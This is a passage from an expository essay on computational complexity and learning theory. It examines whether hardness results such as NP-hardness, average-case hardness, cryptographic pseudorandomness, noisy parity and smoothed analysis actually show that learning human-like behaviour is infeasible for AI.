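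Gyges's remark about structure still applies to how van Rooij and colleagues use the theorem. Their proof covers learners with every inductive bias, but it shows only that each fails on some distribution, and different learners may fail on different ones. Guerzhoy gives the example of convolutional neural networks, the type that Krizhevsky and colleagues used. These networks apply the same small filters at every position in an image, so they can recognise a shape in one corner after seeing it in another. This bias works very well on photographs but would be useless on images with randomly shuffled pixels.

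Inductive bias comes in degrees. At one extreme is a learner with no preferences, which the no-free-lunch theorem shows is useless. At the other is an imaginary learner that has the human program built in and needs no data. Developers need a bias between these extremes that suits human behaviour and that they can discover without already knowing how the mind works. Guerzhoy grants that people may never find a good one for human-level AI. No theorem settles whether they will, and later evidence that trained networks tend to prefer simple rules is more informative than the proof.

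### The limit on program length

Even if the theorem's distributions were realistic, the limit K on the length of the learner's program would leave another gap. If the shortest suitable program has 1,000 bits and K is 1,000, a 2,000-bit program counts as a failure, however well it works.

Neural networks regularly exceed such limits. A program for the brightness task fits in 1,000 bits, while a network with 60 million 32-bit parameters could perform the same task perfectly but takes up 1.9 billion bits. If Dr. Ingenia buys more memory and so raises K, the task becomes easier for a given set of human data, because every program that was acceptable still is, and many longer ones become acceptable too.

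The proof needs the limit. Without it, the learner might return a good program much longer than k when no short one exists. The algorithm for Perfect-vs-Chance would then answer "yes" when the correct answer is "no", and the proof would no longer reach the contradiction it depends on.

Theorists have been trying to prove similar results for learners with more freedom. *Witness Encryption and NP-Hardness of Learning* (Goldberg and Kabanets, 2025) extends Hirahara's result from programs to circuits. It covers agnostic learning, in which the labels need not follow any rule exactly and the learner has to do about as well as the best rule in a class. The paper proves that learning circuits of a certain size is NP-hard even if the learner may answer with circuits that are larger by a factor of n^(1/(log log n)^c), for an unspecified constant c. With c = 1 and base-2 logarithms, the factor is about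 25 when n is a million, which is far less freedom than engineers have.

Goldberg and Kabanets also prove NP-hardness for fully improper learners, but only in modified settings. One involves circuits that can consult a given random string, and another involves programs for a machine that can directly access any location in its memory. In 2025, Blanc, Koch and colleagues also proved NP-hardness for improper learners by limiting the amount of data. For ordinary circuits with no data limit, Goldberg and Kabanets call NP-hardness of improper learning "a major open question".

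They also give a reason to think the answer is yes, based on witness encryption, a proposed form of cryptography in which a puzzle takes the place of a key. For example, someone could encrypt a message with a crossword, and anyone who had solved the crossword could read it. If the puzzle has no solution, nobody can read the message.

To turn this into a learning problem, we take a SAT formula as the puzzle. We encrypt a random bit with the formula and give the learner the encrypted text as the input and the bit as its label. If the formula has a solution, a small circuit with the solution built in can decrypt every input to recover its label. If it has none, no polynomial-size circuit can distinguish encryptions of 0 from encryptions of 1 noticeably better than chance. We could therefore use a fast learner to determine whether the formula has a solution, even if the learner output a circuit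 far larger than necessary. This means that if secure witness encryption exists for SAT, improper learning is NP-hard. Goldberg and Kabanets also prove the converse for a restricted kind of reduction.

Cryptographers have candidate constructions of witness encryption, but they have not proved any of them secure unconditionally. An unconditional proof that improper learning is NP-hard would also be difficult to find. Goldberg and Kabanets show that such a proof, if it used a reduction from a broad class, would let cryptographers build a form of one-way function from the worst-case hardness of NP alone. One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most theorists believe they exist, but nobody knows how to derive them from so weak an assumption.

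The length limit is therefore the less serious of the theorem's two gaps for a forecaster. Cryptography already gives strong reasons to believe that improper learning is hard in the worst case, and further work may derive this from NP-hardness. But the examples in the witness encryption argument are encrypted bits, so removing the length limit this way would not bring the theorem any closer to covering human behaviour.

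### What a repaired theorem would need

Guerzhoy does not claim that human behaviour is easy to learn, and thinks someone could conceivably reduce a known hard problem to learning from real human data. Such a proof would need to start from a mathematical definition of "human-like". The 2024 paper assigns each situation a set B_s of human-like behaviours, but does not specify which behaviours it contains. Without that information, no proof can show that a constructed distribution is human-like.

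The theorem would also have to define a family of distributions. A single distribution isn't enough, because a learner could have the answer built in, and the family of all samplable distributions is too wide. One candidate is the set of distributions that possible people or societies with different languages, customs and knowledge would produce. The reduction would then have to turn every SAT formula into a member of this family, so that a fast learner for that possible society would reveal whether the formula has a solution. Nobody has done anything like this, and it is hard to see how a society's customs could encode a large formula unless the society had already solved it.

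The learner in the theorem would need the same advantages as real developers. It should be free to return programs much longer than the shortest one, and to use an inductive bias based on what people already know about human behaviour. The part of the behaviour that is hard to learn would have to be large enough to keep the learner below the required standard. If the theorem covered only a subset of human behaviour, it would, as Guerzhoy says, need an argument that this subset is of interest in itself.

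A worst-case theorem that met all these conditions would still show only that at least one possible society is hard to learn from, and ours might be easy. To make it likely that ours is hard, the theorem would have to show that most societies in the family are hard to learn from.

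## Average-case hardness, when typical inputs are hard too

A theorem showing that most members of a family are hard would belong to average-case complexity, a theory that Leonid Levin began in the 1980s. It studies a problem together with a probability distribution over its inputs, because how hard the problem is can depend on the distribution. For example, finding a factor of a random whole number is easy at least half the time, since half of all whole numbers are even, but the RSA cipher relies on the difficulty of doing the same for the product of two random 300-digit primes.

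### Levin's definition

Under Levin's definition, an algorithm's running time T is polynomial on average if, for some constant ε > 0, the expected value of T^ε grows no faster than the input length n. *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity* (Impagliazzo, 1995) shows why the definition doesn't simply require the expected value of T to be polynomial. An algorithm that takes n steps on almost every input but 2ⁿ steps on one input in 2ⁿ has an expected time of about n + 1. If a second algorithm takes the square of that time on each input, its expected time is more than 2ⁿ, although squaring normally keeps a polynomial running time polynomial. Taking a small power of T before averaging avoids this problem.

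Impagliazzo gives an equivalent version that is easier to picture. The algorithm receives an input and a tolerance δ. It may answer "don't know" on at most a fraction δ of inputs, it must never be wrong, and its running time must be polynomial in both n and 1/δ. Hard inputs may exist, but the harder they are, the rarer they have to be. If the running time is n²/δ and n is 1,000, the algorithm takes 100 million steps when it may leave 1% of inputs unsolved, and a trillion when it may leave only one in a million unsolved.

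Average-case hardness also comes in degrees. *One-way Functions and Partial MCSP* (Allender, Cheraghchi and colleagues, 2021) calls a yes-or-no problem α-hard on average if every fast algorithm errs on at least a fraction α of the inputs of each large size. If α is 1/n² and the input size n is 1,000, a problem can be this hard and still have a fast algorithm that errs on only one input in a million, which would satisfy most engineers. A hardness result counts against a forecast only if α is large. The extreme case for yes-or-no problems is an α close to one half, where no fast algorithm does noticeably better than a coin flip.

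### Impagliazzo's five worlds

Nobody knows how hard NP problems are on average. Impagliazzo therefore described five possible worlds, each compatible with what theorists had proved. They differ in what a learner could achieve:

| World | What is true there | Learning from examples |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | P = NP, or something close to it | Any task with a short, fast program is learnable |
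| Heuristica | NP is hard in the worst case but easy on average for every samplable distribution | Any efficient rule is learnable on any samplable distribution |
| Pessiland | Some NP problems are hard on average, but one-way functions do not exist | An unknown program is learnable on average |
| Minicrypt | One-way functions exist, but public-key encryption does not | Some efficient rules are unlearnable |
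| Cryptomania | Public-key encryption exists | Some efficient rules are unlearnable |

Impagliazzo explains the worlds through a schoolteacher, Professor Grouse, who wants to humiliate the young Gauss with a problem he cannot solve. In Heuristica such problems exist, but finding them is hard. Grouse might need a week to find a problem that takes Gauss more than a day, and a year to find one that takes him more than a month. People would rarely run into such a problem by accident in ordinary life.

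Heuristica is still worse than Algorithmica because delays can compound. Suppose solving a problem takes twice as long as thinking it up, and each problem arises from the solution to the previous one. If the first problem took time T to think up, the second arises after 3T, the third after 9T, and the eleventh after 59,049T.

The Ingenia Theorem could be true in Heuristica with little practical effect. The theorem needs only worst-case hardness against randomised algorithms, which can hold in Heuristica. But NP is easy on average there, and *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026), a survey, explains that this gives a fast learner for every rule that small circuits can compute, on every samplable distribution, provided the learner may return a program longer than the shortest one. So P ≠ NP is not known to make learning hard in the sense that matters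 to an engineer.

A general learning method exists even in Pessiland. Impagliazzo and Levin showed in 1990 that if one-way functions do not exist, a learner can watch an unknown program's inputs and outputs and, in polynomial time on average, predict its behaviour. So the important question for learning is whether one-way functions exist.

Impagliazzo also anticipated Dr. Ingenia's task. He wrote that in Algorithmica, a computer could learn any task humans can do from examples of an expert's work, provided the humans use some simple algorithm. P = NP would therefore make human imitation easy. Van Rooij and colleagues need the converse, that P ≠ NP makes imitation infeasible, and Heuristica and Pessiland show why this does not follow.

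### Why hard worst cases may not make typical cases hard

For some problems, such as the discrete logarithm, theorists can prove that the worst case is no harder than the average case. Given a prime p, a base g and a number h, the task is to find x such that gˣ leaves remainder h when divided by p. Suppose p = 11, g = 2 and h = 9, and we have a solver that works only on typical inputs. We pick a random exponent, say 7, and multiply 9 by 2⁷, which gives remainder 8. This is a random input, whatever h was. The solver finds that 8 = 2³, so x is 3 − 7 = −4, which is equivalent to 6 because the remainders of the powers of 2 repeat every ten steps. We can check that 2⁶ = 64 leaves remainder 9. An algorithm that solved even 1% of inputs could solve all of them by retrying with new random exponents and checking each answer.

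*Hardness of Range Avoidance and Proof Complexity Generators from Demi-Bits* (2025) lists other problems with such reductions, including some lattice problems, but none that are NP-complete. Joan Feigenbaum and Lance Fortnow, and later Andrej Bogdanov and Luca Trevisan, found a reason. If an NP-complete problem had a reduction of this kind that treated the solver as a black box and fixed all its queries in advance, the polynomial hierarchy, a series of increasingly complex problem classes built on NP, would collapse to a low level. Most theorists think no such collapse occurs.

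Dan Gutfreund, Ronen Shaltiel and Amnon Ta-Shma proved a weaker link between worst-case and average-case hardness, according to *The Gap Between Average-Case and Worst-Case Complexity* (Goldberg, Hu and colleagues, 2026). They showed that if NP is hard in the worst case for randomised algorithms, then every fast algorithm has some samplable distribution on which it often errs. But different algorithms may have different bad distributions, as in the 2024 proof about learners.

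Hirahara made the main advance in 2021 by looking inside the solver, showing that if every problem in the polynomial hierarchy is easy on average, then each can be solved in 2^O(n/log n) steps even in the worst case. Ignoring constants, that is about 2¹⁰⁰ steps at n = 1,000, compared with 2¹⁰⁰⁰ for trying every possible solution. A proof that ruled out Heuristica would have to reduce this bound to a polynomial.

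Several results since 2022 have clarified what such a proof requires. Lijie Chen, Hirahara and Neekon Vafa derived average-case hardness for NP from stronger worst-case assumptions about exact running times. Hirahara had earlier shown that proving a particular compression problem NP-complete would rule out Heuristica. In 2023 Huang, Ilango and Ren proved in *NP-Hardness of Approximating Meta-Complexity* that this problem is NP-complete if certain cryptography is secure. As they point out, that cryptography would already make NP hard on average, so the result is mainly evidence that Hirahara's approach can work.

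In October 2026 Goldberg, Hu and colleagues showed that the question for the polynomial hierarchy is equivalent to one about compression. Suppose an algorithm can distinguish strings that a short program can print in time t from strings that no program of about that length can print even in a much longer time, such as t². The programs may use a solver for problems in the hierarchy. The compression question is whether such an algorithm always yields one that works when the longer time is only t plus a fixed polynomial in the string's length. The paper also proves that no relativizing argument, meaning one that remains valid when every machine gets the same extra source of answers, can show that it does.

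Even a proof that NP is hard on average would be about some samplable distribution, possibly one designed to be hard. Bogdanov and Trevisan wrote in their survey, *Average-Case Complexity*, that nobody had yet found the right techniques for applying the theory to natural problems and distributions. In Computational Complexity's *Rethinking Heuristica* (2024), Fortnow observed that people solve many NP problems that come up in practice, while cryptography, which requires average-case hardness, remains secure, and that none of the five worlds describes this situation well. Researchers who build SAT solvers suggested to him that the hard problems are the ones designed to be hard. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (November 2026), he could think of hardly any real-world task, apart from breaking codes, that still needed P = NP.

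### Ciphers as learning problems

The strongest case for hardness of learning also comes from code-breaking. The cleanest version uses a pseudorandom function, which takes a secret key and an input. Anyone with the key can compute the output quickly, but without it, no fast test can distinguish the function from one whose outputs came from coin flips. For example, cryptographers believe that when the standard cipher AES encrypts a 128-bit block with a random 128-bit key, the first bit of the result is unpredictable without the key.

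By the earlier formula, about 9,600 examples are enough to learn 128 unknown bits with an error rate of 1% and a failure probability of one in a thousand, so data are not the obstacle. But trying all 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible keys at a billion a second would take about 10²² years.

Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira give the proof that no learner can avoid this search. Suppose a fast learner could predict the output on a new random input 51% of the time. A tester who wants to know whether an unknown function is pseudorandom or truly random could then do the following:

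1. Set one random input aside.
2. Train the learner on the function's outputs for other random inputs.
3. Check the learner's prediction for the input set aside.

The learner's prediction is right 50% of the time if the function is truly random, because the correct answer is a coin flip it has never seen, and 51% of the time if the function is pseudorandom. After 100,000 repetitions, the tester could tell the two apart with less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of error. But by definition no fast test can distinguish a pseudorandom function from a truly random one, so the learner cannot exist.

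This result avoids several weaknesses of the Ingenia Theorem. The inputs are uniformly random, nearly every key is hard, and the learner may return a program of any feasible length. The result also doesn't depend on a special tolerance for errors, because the learner cannot do better than guessing.

In 1989, Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant used public-key encryption to prove that some simple rules are hard to learn. In a toy version of RSA, a public-key encryption scheme, the public key consists of the numbers 33 and 3, and a message x is encrypted as the remainder of x³ after division by 33. The message 5 becomes 26, since 125 = 3 × 33 + 26. Anyone can choose random messages, encrypt them and label each encrypted number "odd" or "even" according to the original message, so 26 is labeled "odd" because 5 is odd. With real keys, whose first number has around 600 digits, a learner that predicted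 these labels slightly better than chance could be used to recover whole messages.

The secret exponent for decryption is 7, and 26⁷ leaves remainder 5. Kearns and Valiant simplified the target rule by putting some of the work in the input. Along with 26, the learner sees the remainders of 26² and 26⁴, which are 16 and 25. Since 7 = 1 + 2 + 4, decryption only requires multiplying 26, 16 and 25 and taking the remainder, which is again 5. The secret is which of the listed numbers to multiply. A small neural network with a fixed number of layers (technically, a threshold circuit) can do this multiplication. So unless someone can break RSA, some shallow networks compute rules that no fast learner can find from examples.

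The success of deep learning does not contradict these results. Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira note that the theorems concern learners guaranteed to work on all small circuits. Nobody has shown that current methods have such a guarantee or break standard cryptography.

### Parity with noise

A hard learning problem need not look like a cipher. Elimination finds a parity function easily from clean labels, but it fails badly when some labels are wrong. Suppose there are three input bits and the hidden set consists of the first and third. Let s₁, s₂ and s₃ be 1 for bits in the set and 0 for the others. Each example gives an equation in which 1 + 1 = 0:

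| Input | Left-hand side | Correct label | Noisy label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | s₁ + s₂ | 1 | 1 |
| 011 | s₂ + s₃ | 1 | 0 |
| 111 | s₁ + s₂ + s₃ | 0 | 0 |

With the correct labels, the first and third equations give s₃ = 1, the second then gives s₂ = 0, and the first gives s₁ = 1. With the noisy labels, the same steps give s₃ = 1, s₂ = 1 and s₁ = 0, so the learner selects the second and third bits. The resulting rule agrees with the true one on only half of all inputs, so one wrong label has made the learner no more accurate than random guessing.

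For three bits, the learner can collect more examples and see which of the eight possible rules fits best. With 1,000 bits and 10% of labels wrong, roughly 2,000 examples contain enough information, but there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ rules to compare. The learner could instead treat 1,000 examples as equations and solve them, but this works only if all their labels are correct, which happens less than once in 10⁴⁵ attempts. A faster method, which Avrim Blum, Adam Kalai and Hal Wasserman published in 2003, still needs roughly 2^(n/log n) steps for n bits. Cryptographers trust the problem's difficulty enough to base ciphers on it.

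As with the discrete logarithm, a learner that worked for typical hidden sets could be used to learn any hidden set. It could add a randomly chosen parity to every label, which makes the hidden set random, then undo the change at the end.

The difficulty depends on the size of the hidden set. If the set is known to contain only 3 of 100 bits, a learner can easily find it by trying all 161,700 possibilities, even with noisy labels. Neural networks can also learn parities of only a few bits from clean labels.

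### Refuting random formulas

In 2014, Amit Daniely, Nati Linial and Shai Shalev-Shwartz introduced another source of hardness, based on random logical formulas instead of ciphers. A random formula with enough clauses for its number of variables is almost certainly unsatisfiable. A refuter is an algorithm that labels most such formulas unsatisfiable and never gives that label to a formula that has a solution. Theorists conjecture that no fast refuter exists when the number of clauses is not too large.

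The proof connects this to learning by turning the clauses of a formula into labelled examples. If the formula has a solution, a simple rule based on that solution fits the labels, whereas the labels from a random formula behave like coin flips. A learner trains on a small part of the data and predicts the rest. If it succeeds, the formula may have a solution. If it does no better than chance, no simple rule can fit the data, so the formula is unsatisfiable. A fast learner would therefore provide a fast refuter. The test uses only the predictions, so the argument also covers improper learners.

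Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz used this method in 2016 for formulas like the three-term ones in Servedio's example. They showed that if the number of terms may grow with n, even improper learning is hard under their assumption. In 2020, Daniely and Gal Vardi extended the approach to two-layer neural networks with random weights. No fast learner succeeds for most such networks on every input distribution. Typical weights alone therefore don't make learning easy, although typical weights together with natural data might.

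These assumptions have been tested for less time than those behind standard ciphers. In 2015 Sarah Allen, Ryan O'Donnell and David Witmer disproved the broad assumption in the 2014 paper by finding refutation algorithms for many kinds of random constraints. The 2016 result relies on a narrower assumption.

### How safe the assumptions are

No one has proved that one-way functions exist. *Some background on the possibility of an impending cryptographic disaster* (benwr, 2026) notes that there are only problems people suspect are hard, and that someone could find a fast algorithm tomorrow. AI has made this less hypothetical. *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (Birch, 2026) describes how Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found a hidden symmetry in HAWK, a proposed signature scheme that experts had studied for two years. For the smallest test version, this cut the work needed to recover a key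 from about 2⁶⁴ operations to 2³⁸, and the designers withdrew the scheme. The model worked from the scheme's public mathematics and did not learn to forge signatures by training on examples.

In October 2026, two algorithms disproved a more famous assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that SAT with three variables per clause requires a number of steps exponential in the number of variables. One appeared in Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), and the other came from OpenAI. Results that assumed the hypothesis have lost their premise, including the exponential learning time in Blanc and colleagues' example about data. There has been no practical effect so far. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm is still an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. The new algorithms are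 also not polynomial, so they don't refute P ≠ NP or the cryptographic assumptions.

Roberts (2026), in *A 'Mathpocalypse' is freaking out cyber and finance experts*, quotes a cybersecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University who warned in October that "we might lose public key cryptography". That loss alone would move us from Cryptomania to Minicrypt, where pseudorandom functions still exist, so some efficient rules would remain unlearnable. Only the loss of one-way functions would remove the cryptographic barrier to learning, which would make AI easier to build.

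### Unlearnable functions in human behaviour

In practice, these theorems rule out learning a secure cipher from its inputs and outputs. A developer should not expect a model to predict AES outputs under an unknown key, however large the network and the training set. The model can still run AES when given the key. How much the theorems should move a forecast depends on how much of human behaviour resembles predicting AES outputs without the key.

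People could in principle do some cryptography in their heads. Encrypting one block with AES takes at least 160 table look-ups, so it would require at least pencil and paper, but an identification scheme that Nicholas Hopper and Manuel Blum proposed in 2001 is simple enough. It relies on parity with noise. Suppose a user memorises 15 positions in a string of 200 bits. The computer shows a random string, and the user answers whether the memorised positions contain an odd number of 1s, occasionally giving a wrong answer on purpose. An eavesdropper who wants to imitate the user faces about 10²² possible sets of positions. People can carry out far more complicated procedures with writing, which Hamilton and colleagues describe as an external memory that extends what societies can compute.

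As with the one-time pad, failing to imitate this user would not put an AI below human level. If the AI were told the 15 positions, it could answer as well as anyone. Impagliazzo made a related point about Algorithmica, where nobody could prove their identity by what they know because learning programs could mimic any person. Cryptographic hardness protects such secrets, but forecasts about doing a job competently don't require an AI to pass as a particular person who has one. If one yes-or-no response in a thousand depended on an unlearnable function, guessing those responses would add only 0.05 percentage points to an AI's error rate.

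It would be more troubling if ordinary perception or judgement contained functions of this kind without anyone having put them there. Kearns and Valiant showed that even shallow networks can compute them, so the brain could too. No theorem rules this out, but there are reasons to doubt that it is common. Children learn language and customs largely from other people's behaviour, so the human brain, at least, can learn those parts of behaviour in a feasible time. This leaves open how hard it would be for a machine to acquire whatever the brain brings to the task from birth. Ciphers are also unusual functions, because their designers make sure that changing one input bit changes about half of the output bits, whereas people usually respond in similar ways to similar situations. People do sometimes benefit from being unpredictable, as when a footballer takes a penalty, but an AI can match that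 by choosing at random.

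## Smoothed analysis, when small random changes remove the hardness

Some inputs are hard only because of an exact coincidence among their numbers, and almost any small change makes them easy. In 2001 Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng used this observation to develop smoothed analysis, which measures an algorithm's expected running time after a small random change to the worst input. This places it between worst-case and average-case analysis. They wanted to explain why the simplex method has been fast in practice since the 1940s, even though it takes exponential time on specially constructed problems.

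### The simplex puzzle

The simplex method solves linear programs, which are problems of maximizing a weighted sum subject to limits on other weighted sums. Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Discover the Optimal Way To Optimize* (2025) gives the example of a company that makes armoires, beds and chairs. Its profit is proportional to 3a + 2b + c, where a, b and c are the numbers of each it makes in a month. It can make at most 50 items, including at most 20 armoires, and has wood for fewer than 24 chairs. The permitted combinations form a solid with flat faces, and the highest profit occurs at one of its corners. The simplex method, which George Dantzig introduced in 1947, moves along the edges from corner to corner, improving the profit at each step. Starting from no furniture, it can first go to 20 armoires, which raises the profit from 0 to 60, and then add 30 beds, which raises it to 120.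 It stops there because no neighbouring corner is better.

In 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty constructed linear programs that make this walk extremely long. A version with three variables asks for the largest z under these limits:

- 0 ≤ x ≤ 1
- x/4 ≤ y ≤ 1 − x/4
- y/4 ≤ z ≤ 1 − y/4

The solid is a slightly squashed cube. One edge connects the corner where all three variables are 0 to the best corner, where z is 1. But under Bland's rule, which changes the lowest-numbered variable that improves the result, the method visits all eight corners, and z rises through 0, 1/16, 3/16, 1/4, 3/4, 13/16, 15/16 and 1. With 50 variables, the same construction takes about 10¹⁵ steps.

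Bach and Huiberts report in *Optimal Smoothed Analysis of the Simplex Method* (2025) that the number of steps the simplex method takes in practice grows roughly in proportion to the problem's dimensions. Earlier theorists had proved that the method is fast on random linear programs, but real ones have a recognisable structure that random ones lack.

### Smoothed cost

Spielman and Teng (2001), in *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms*, define the smoothed cost of an algorithm on inputs of size n as

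max over x of E[cost on x + σ‖x‖g]

Here x is an input of size n chosen by an adversary, ‖x‖ measures its magnitude, and g is a list of independent random numbers from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The parameter σ sets the amount of noise. If σ is 0, the smoothed cost is the worst-case cost. If σ is very large, the noise outweighs x and the smoothed cost becomes an average-case cost. An algorithm has polynomial smoothed cost if its smoothed cost is bounded by a polynomial in n and 1/σ.

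A made-up example shows why 1/σ appears. Suppose the input is a single number, and an algorithm takes a trillion steps if the number is within 10⁻¹² of 0.5 and 1,000 steps otherwise. If we add noise with a standard deviation σ of 0.01 to the worst input, the result stays in that range with a probability of about 8 in 100 billion, so the expected number of steps is only about 1,080. It rises to about 800,000 when σ is 10⁻⁶ and about 680 billion when σ is 10⁻¹².

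Spielman and Teng proved that a version of the simplex method has polynomial smoothed cost. The main idea of the proof is geometric:

1. This version follows the outline of the solid's shadow on a plane, so the number of corners of the shadow limits the number of steps.
2. The turns at the corners of the shadow add up to 360 degrees. If it has 2⁵⁰ corners, the average turn is less than a trillionth of a degree. If every turn is at least one degree, there are at most 360 corners.
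3. A corner is nearly flat only when the limits that meet there have almost exactly the wrong alignment, and noise makes this unlikely.

The analysis is difficult because the noise also affects which corners exist and which plane the algorithm uses. Spielman and Teng handle the plane's dependence on the noise by splitting the noise into two parts. The first part determines the plane, and the second is too small to move it much but large enough to prevent most nearly flat corners.

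Their bound on the number of steps, for d variables and n constraints, was proportional to σ⁻³⁰d⁵⁵n⁸⁶. With 100 variables, 1,000 constraints and σ = 0.0001, this is 10⁴⁸⁸ if we ignore constant factors. The solid has at most about 10¹⁴⁰ corners, so at this size the polynomial bound is worse than assuming that the method visits every corner. *Upper and Lower Bounds on the Smoothed Complexity of the Simplex Method* (Huiberts, Lee and Zhang, 2022) reduced the bound to σ^(−3/2) d^(13/4) (log n)^(7/4), or about 10¹⁴ steps in the same example. Bach and Huiberts reduced it again in 2025, to σ^(−1/2) d^(11/4) (log n)^(7/4), or about a billion steps. They also proved that no simplex method can have a better power of σ, apart from logarithmic factors.

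Leonid Khachiyan found a polynomial-time algorithm for linear programming in 1979, different from the simplex method, so the problem is not hard in the sense of the Ingenia Theorem. The simplex method therefore shows that a worst-case result about one algorithm can be misleading, but not that noise can overcome NP-hardness. Colouring networks is a better test, since it is NP-hard in general. Spielman and Teng cite an algorithm by Avrim Blum and Joel Spencer that colours k-colourable networks in polynomial time when an adversary designs the network and some of its links then change at random. They also cite Uriel Feige and Joe Kilian, who showed for similar problems that much stronger results would have consequences most theorists consider implausible.

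### Whether real problems are noisy

Smoothed analysis explains an algorithm's speed only if real inputs resemble noisy ones. Bach and Huiberts doubt that real linear programs do. Their later critique with two colleagues, *Beyond Smoothed Analysis* (Bach, Black and colleagues, 2025), lists several differences between real linear programs and noisy ones.

In most real linear programs, fewer than 0.1% of the entries are non-zero, but Gaussian noise makes every entry non-zero. Spielman and Teng had suggested adding noise only to the non-zero entries, but Bland's rule still takes an exponential number of steps on the Klee–Minty construction after small changes of this kind, because the construction's fractions of 1/4 don't have to be exact or equal. The theorems also predict that noisier data make the method faster, while software manuals advise users to enter data as precisely as possible. Real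 entries may also depend on one another in ways that independent noise destroys. In one well-known test problem, random changes of 0.1% to the entries of a single constraint made the original solution violate it by 150% on average.

Bach and colleagues offer a different explanation, based on textbooks, source code and interviews with developers. Solvers rescale their inputs, tolerate tiny violations of the constraints and slightly perturb the bounds. The team proves that a simplex method with these features runs in expected polynomial time. Companies had relied on the method for over seventy years by then, so evidence that an algorithm works can come long before an agreed theory of why it works.

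### Noise in learning problems

In learning, one natural place to add noise is the input distribution. In *Learning and smoothed analysis*, Kalai, Samorodnitsky and Teng (2009) let an adversary choose the target rule and the approximate probability that each input bit is 1. The exact probabilities are then drawn at random from a small range. The bits are independent.

They found polynomial-time learners for DNF formulas and decision trees in this setting. DNF formulas have the same form as the three-term formulas in Servedio's example but can have many more terms. Decision trees reach an answer by checking one bit after another, and the decision-tree learner does almost as well as the best tree even if no tree fits the labels exactly. Earlier fast learners for these problems needed labels for inputs they chose themselves.

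Parity functions show why the noise helps. Suppose the label is the parity of three bits. If all bits are fair coin flips, no single bit gives any information about the label. But if each bit is 1 with probability 0.7, the label is 1 in 58% of the examples where the first relevant bit is 1, and in 42% of those where it is 0. Irrelevant bits don't affect how often the label is 1, so a learner can test each bit separately. It needs 1,000 tests to find 10 relevant bits among 1,000, even though there are 2.6 × 10²³ possible sets of 10.

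The difference shrinks quickly as the number of relevant bits grows. With 10 relevant bits it is about 0.03 percentage points, which a learner can detect with tens of millions of examples. With 100 it is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁰, too small for anyone to detect. Kalai and colleagues proved a general version of this for arbitrary rules. For almost all settings of the probabilities, if a small group of bits (about log n) is strongly correlated with the label, every smaller group within it is noticeably correlated with the label too. The learner can therefore assemble the important groups one bit at a time.

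ID3, a common decision-tree algorithm, also looks for individually informative bits. *ID3 Learns Juntas for Smoothed Product Distributions* (Brutzkus, Daniely and Malach, 2019) proves that, in the same setting, ID3 can learn any rule that depends on only log n of the n bits.

The assumption that bits are independent is unrealistic, since neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar colours. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real attributes, such as age, height and weight in medical records, are correlated.

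*Smoothed Analysis for Learning Concepts with Low Intrinsic Dimension* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2024) avoids this assumption by changing the standard of success. The learner receives the original data, but only has to do about as well as the best rule in a class would do if noise shifted every input slightly. Suppose a rule divides points with a straight boundary and labels them all correctly, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. If every point is 0.3 from the boundary, the noise causes errors only 0.1% of the time, so the learner has to be almost perfect. At a distance of 0.001, the error rate rises to 49.6%, and random guessing is good enough.

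Under this standard, Chandrasekaran and colleagues obtain learners for rules that depend on the input only through a few directions, such as a loan decision based on two weighted sums of an applicant's data. The running time is polynomial in the number of features if the number of directions (the rule's intrinsic dimension), the noise level and the error tolerance are fixed, the boundary is not too convoluted, and extreme inputs are rare. The inputs may come from the discrete distributions that theorists often use in hardness proofs. For straight boundaries, learning is hard on arbitrary data even for improper learners that only have to do slightly better than chance. The new result implies that this hardness depends on data very close to the boundary or on extreme inputs.

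*Constructive Approximation under Carleman's Condition, with Applications to Smoothed Analysis* (2025) extends the approach to a wider range of input distributions, and *Smoothed Agnostic Learning of Halfspaces over the Hypercube* (2025) extends it to straight boundaries for strings of bits, with random bit flips as the noise.

But the computation needed still rises steeply as the noise shrinks. *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Smoothed Agnostic Learning* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2026) shows that learners which use only averages over the data need roughly d^(1/σ²) operations to learn straight boundaries in d dimensions, where σ is the size of the noise relative to the spread of the data. This nearly matches the best known algorithm. Ignoring constants in the exponent, with d = 1,000 this is 10¹² operations when σ is 1/2 and 10³⁰⁰ when σ is 1/10. The proof covers many of the standard techniques,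 but not every possible learner.

### Neural networks that stay hard to learn

Smoothed analysis can also add noise to the rule being learned. Pranjal Awasthi and colleagues found in 2021 that if an adversary chooses a two-layer neural network and its weights are then slightly changed at random, a polynomial-time learner can predict its outputs on Gaussian inputs. *Computational Complexity of Learning Neural Networks* (Daniely, Srebro and Vardi, 2023) showed that this result probably doesn't extend to three layers. It also showed that two-layer networks stay hard to learn when noise affects both the weights and the inputs, if the inputs start as strings of mostly 1s with occasional 0s.

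Both proofs assume that local pseudorandom generators exist. Such a generator expands a short secret string into a much longer one. Each output bit depends on only a few secret bits, yet no fast test can reliably distinguish the output from random bits. Daniely and colleagues build the secret into a network's weights, so a fast algorithm for learning the network would also provide a fast way to distinguish the generator's output from random bits.

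The network has to work despite the noise. Its neurons output 0 for any negative input and pass positive inputs on unchanged. The construction keeps the input to each important neuron either below −1 or above 2, except on a few inputs that the proof handles separately. The noise changes these values by at most 1/2, which is too little to switch a neuron on or off. Digital computers tolerate fluctuating voltages in much the same way. But the permitted noise shrinks as the network grows, so the theorem leaves open whether larger noise would make learning easy.

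### Which hardness proofs survive

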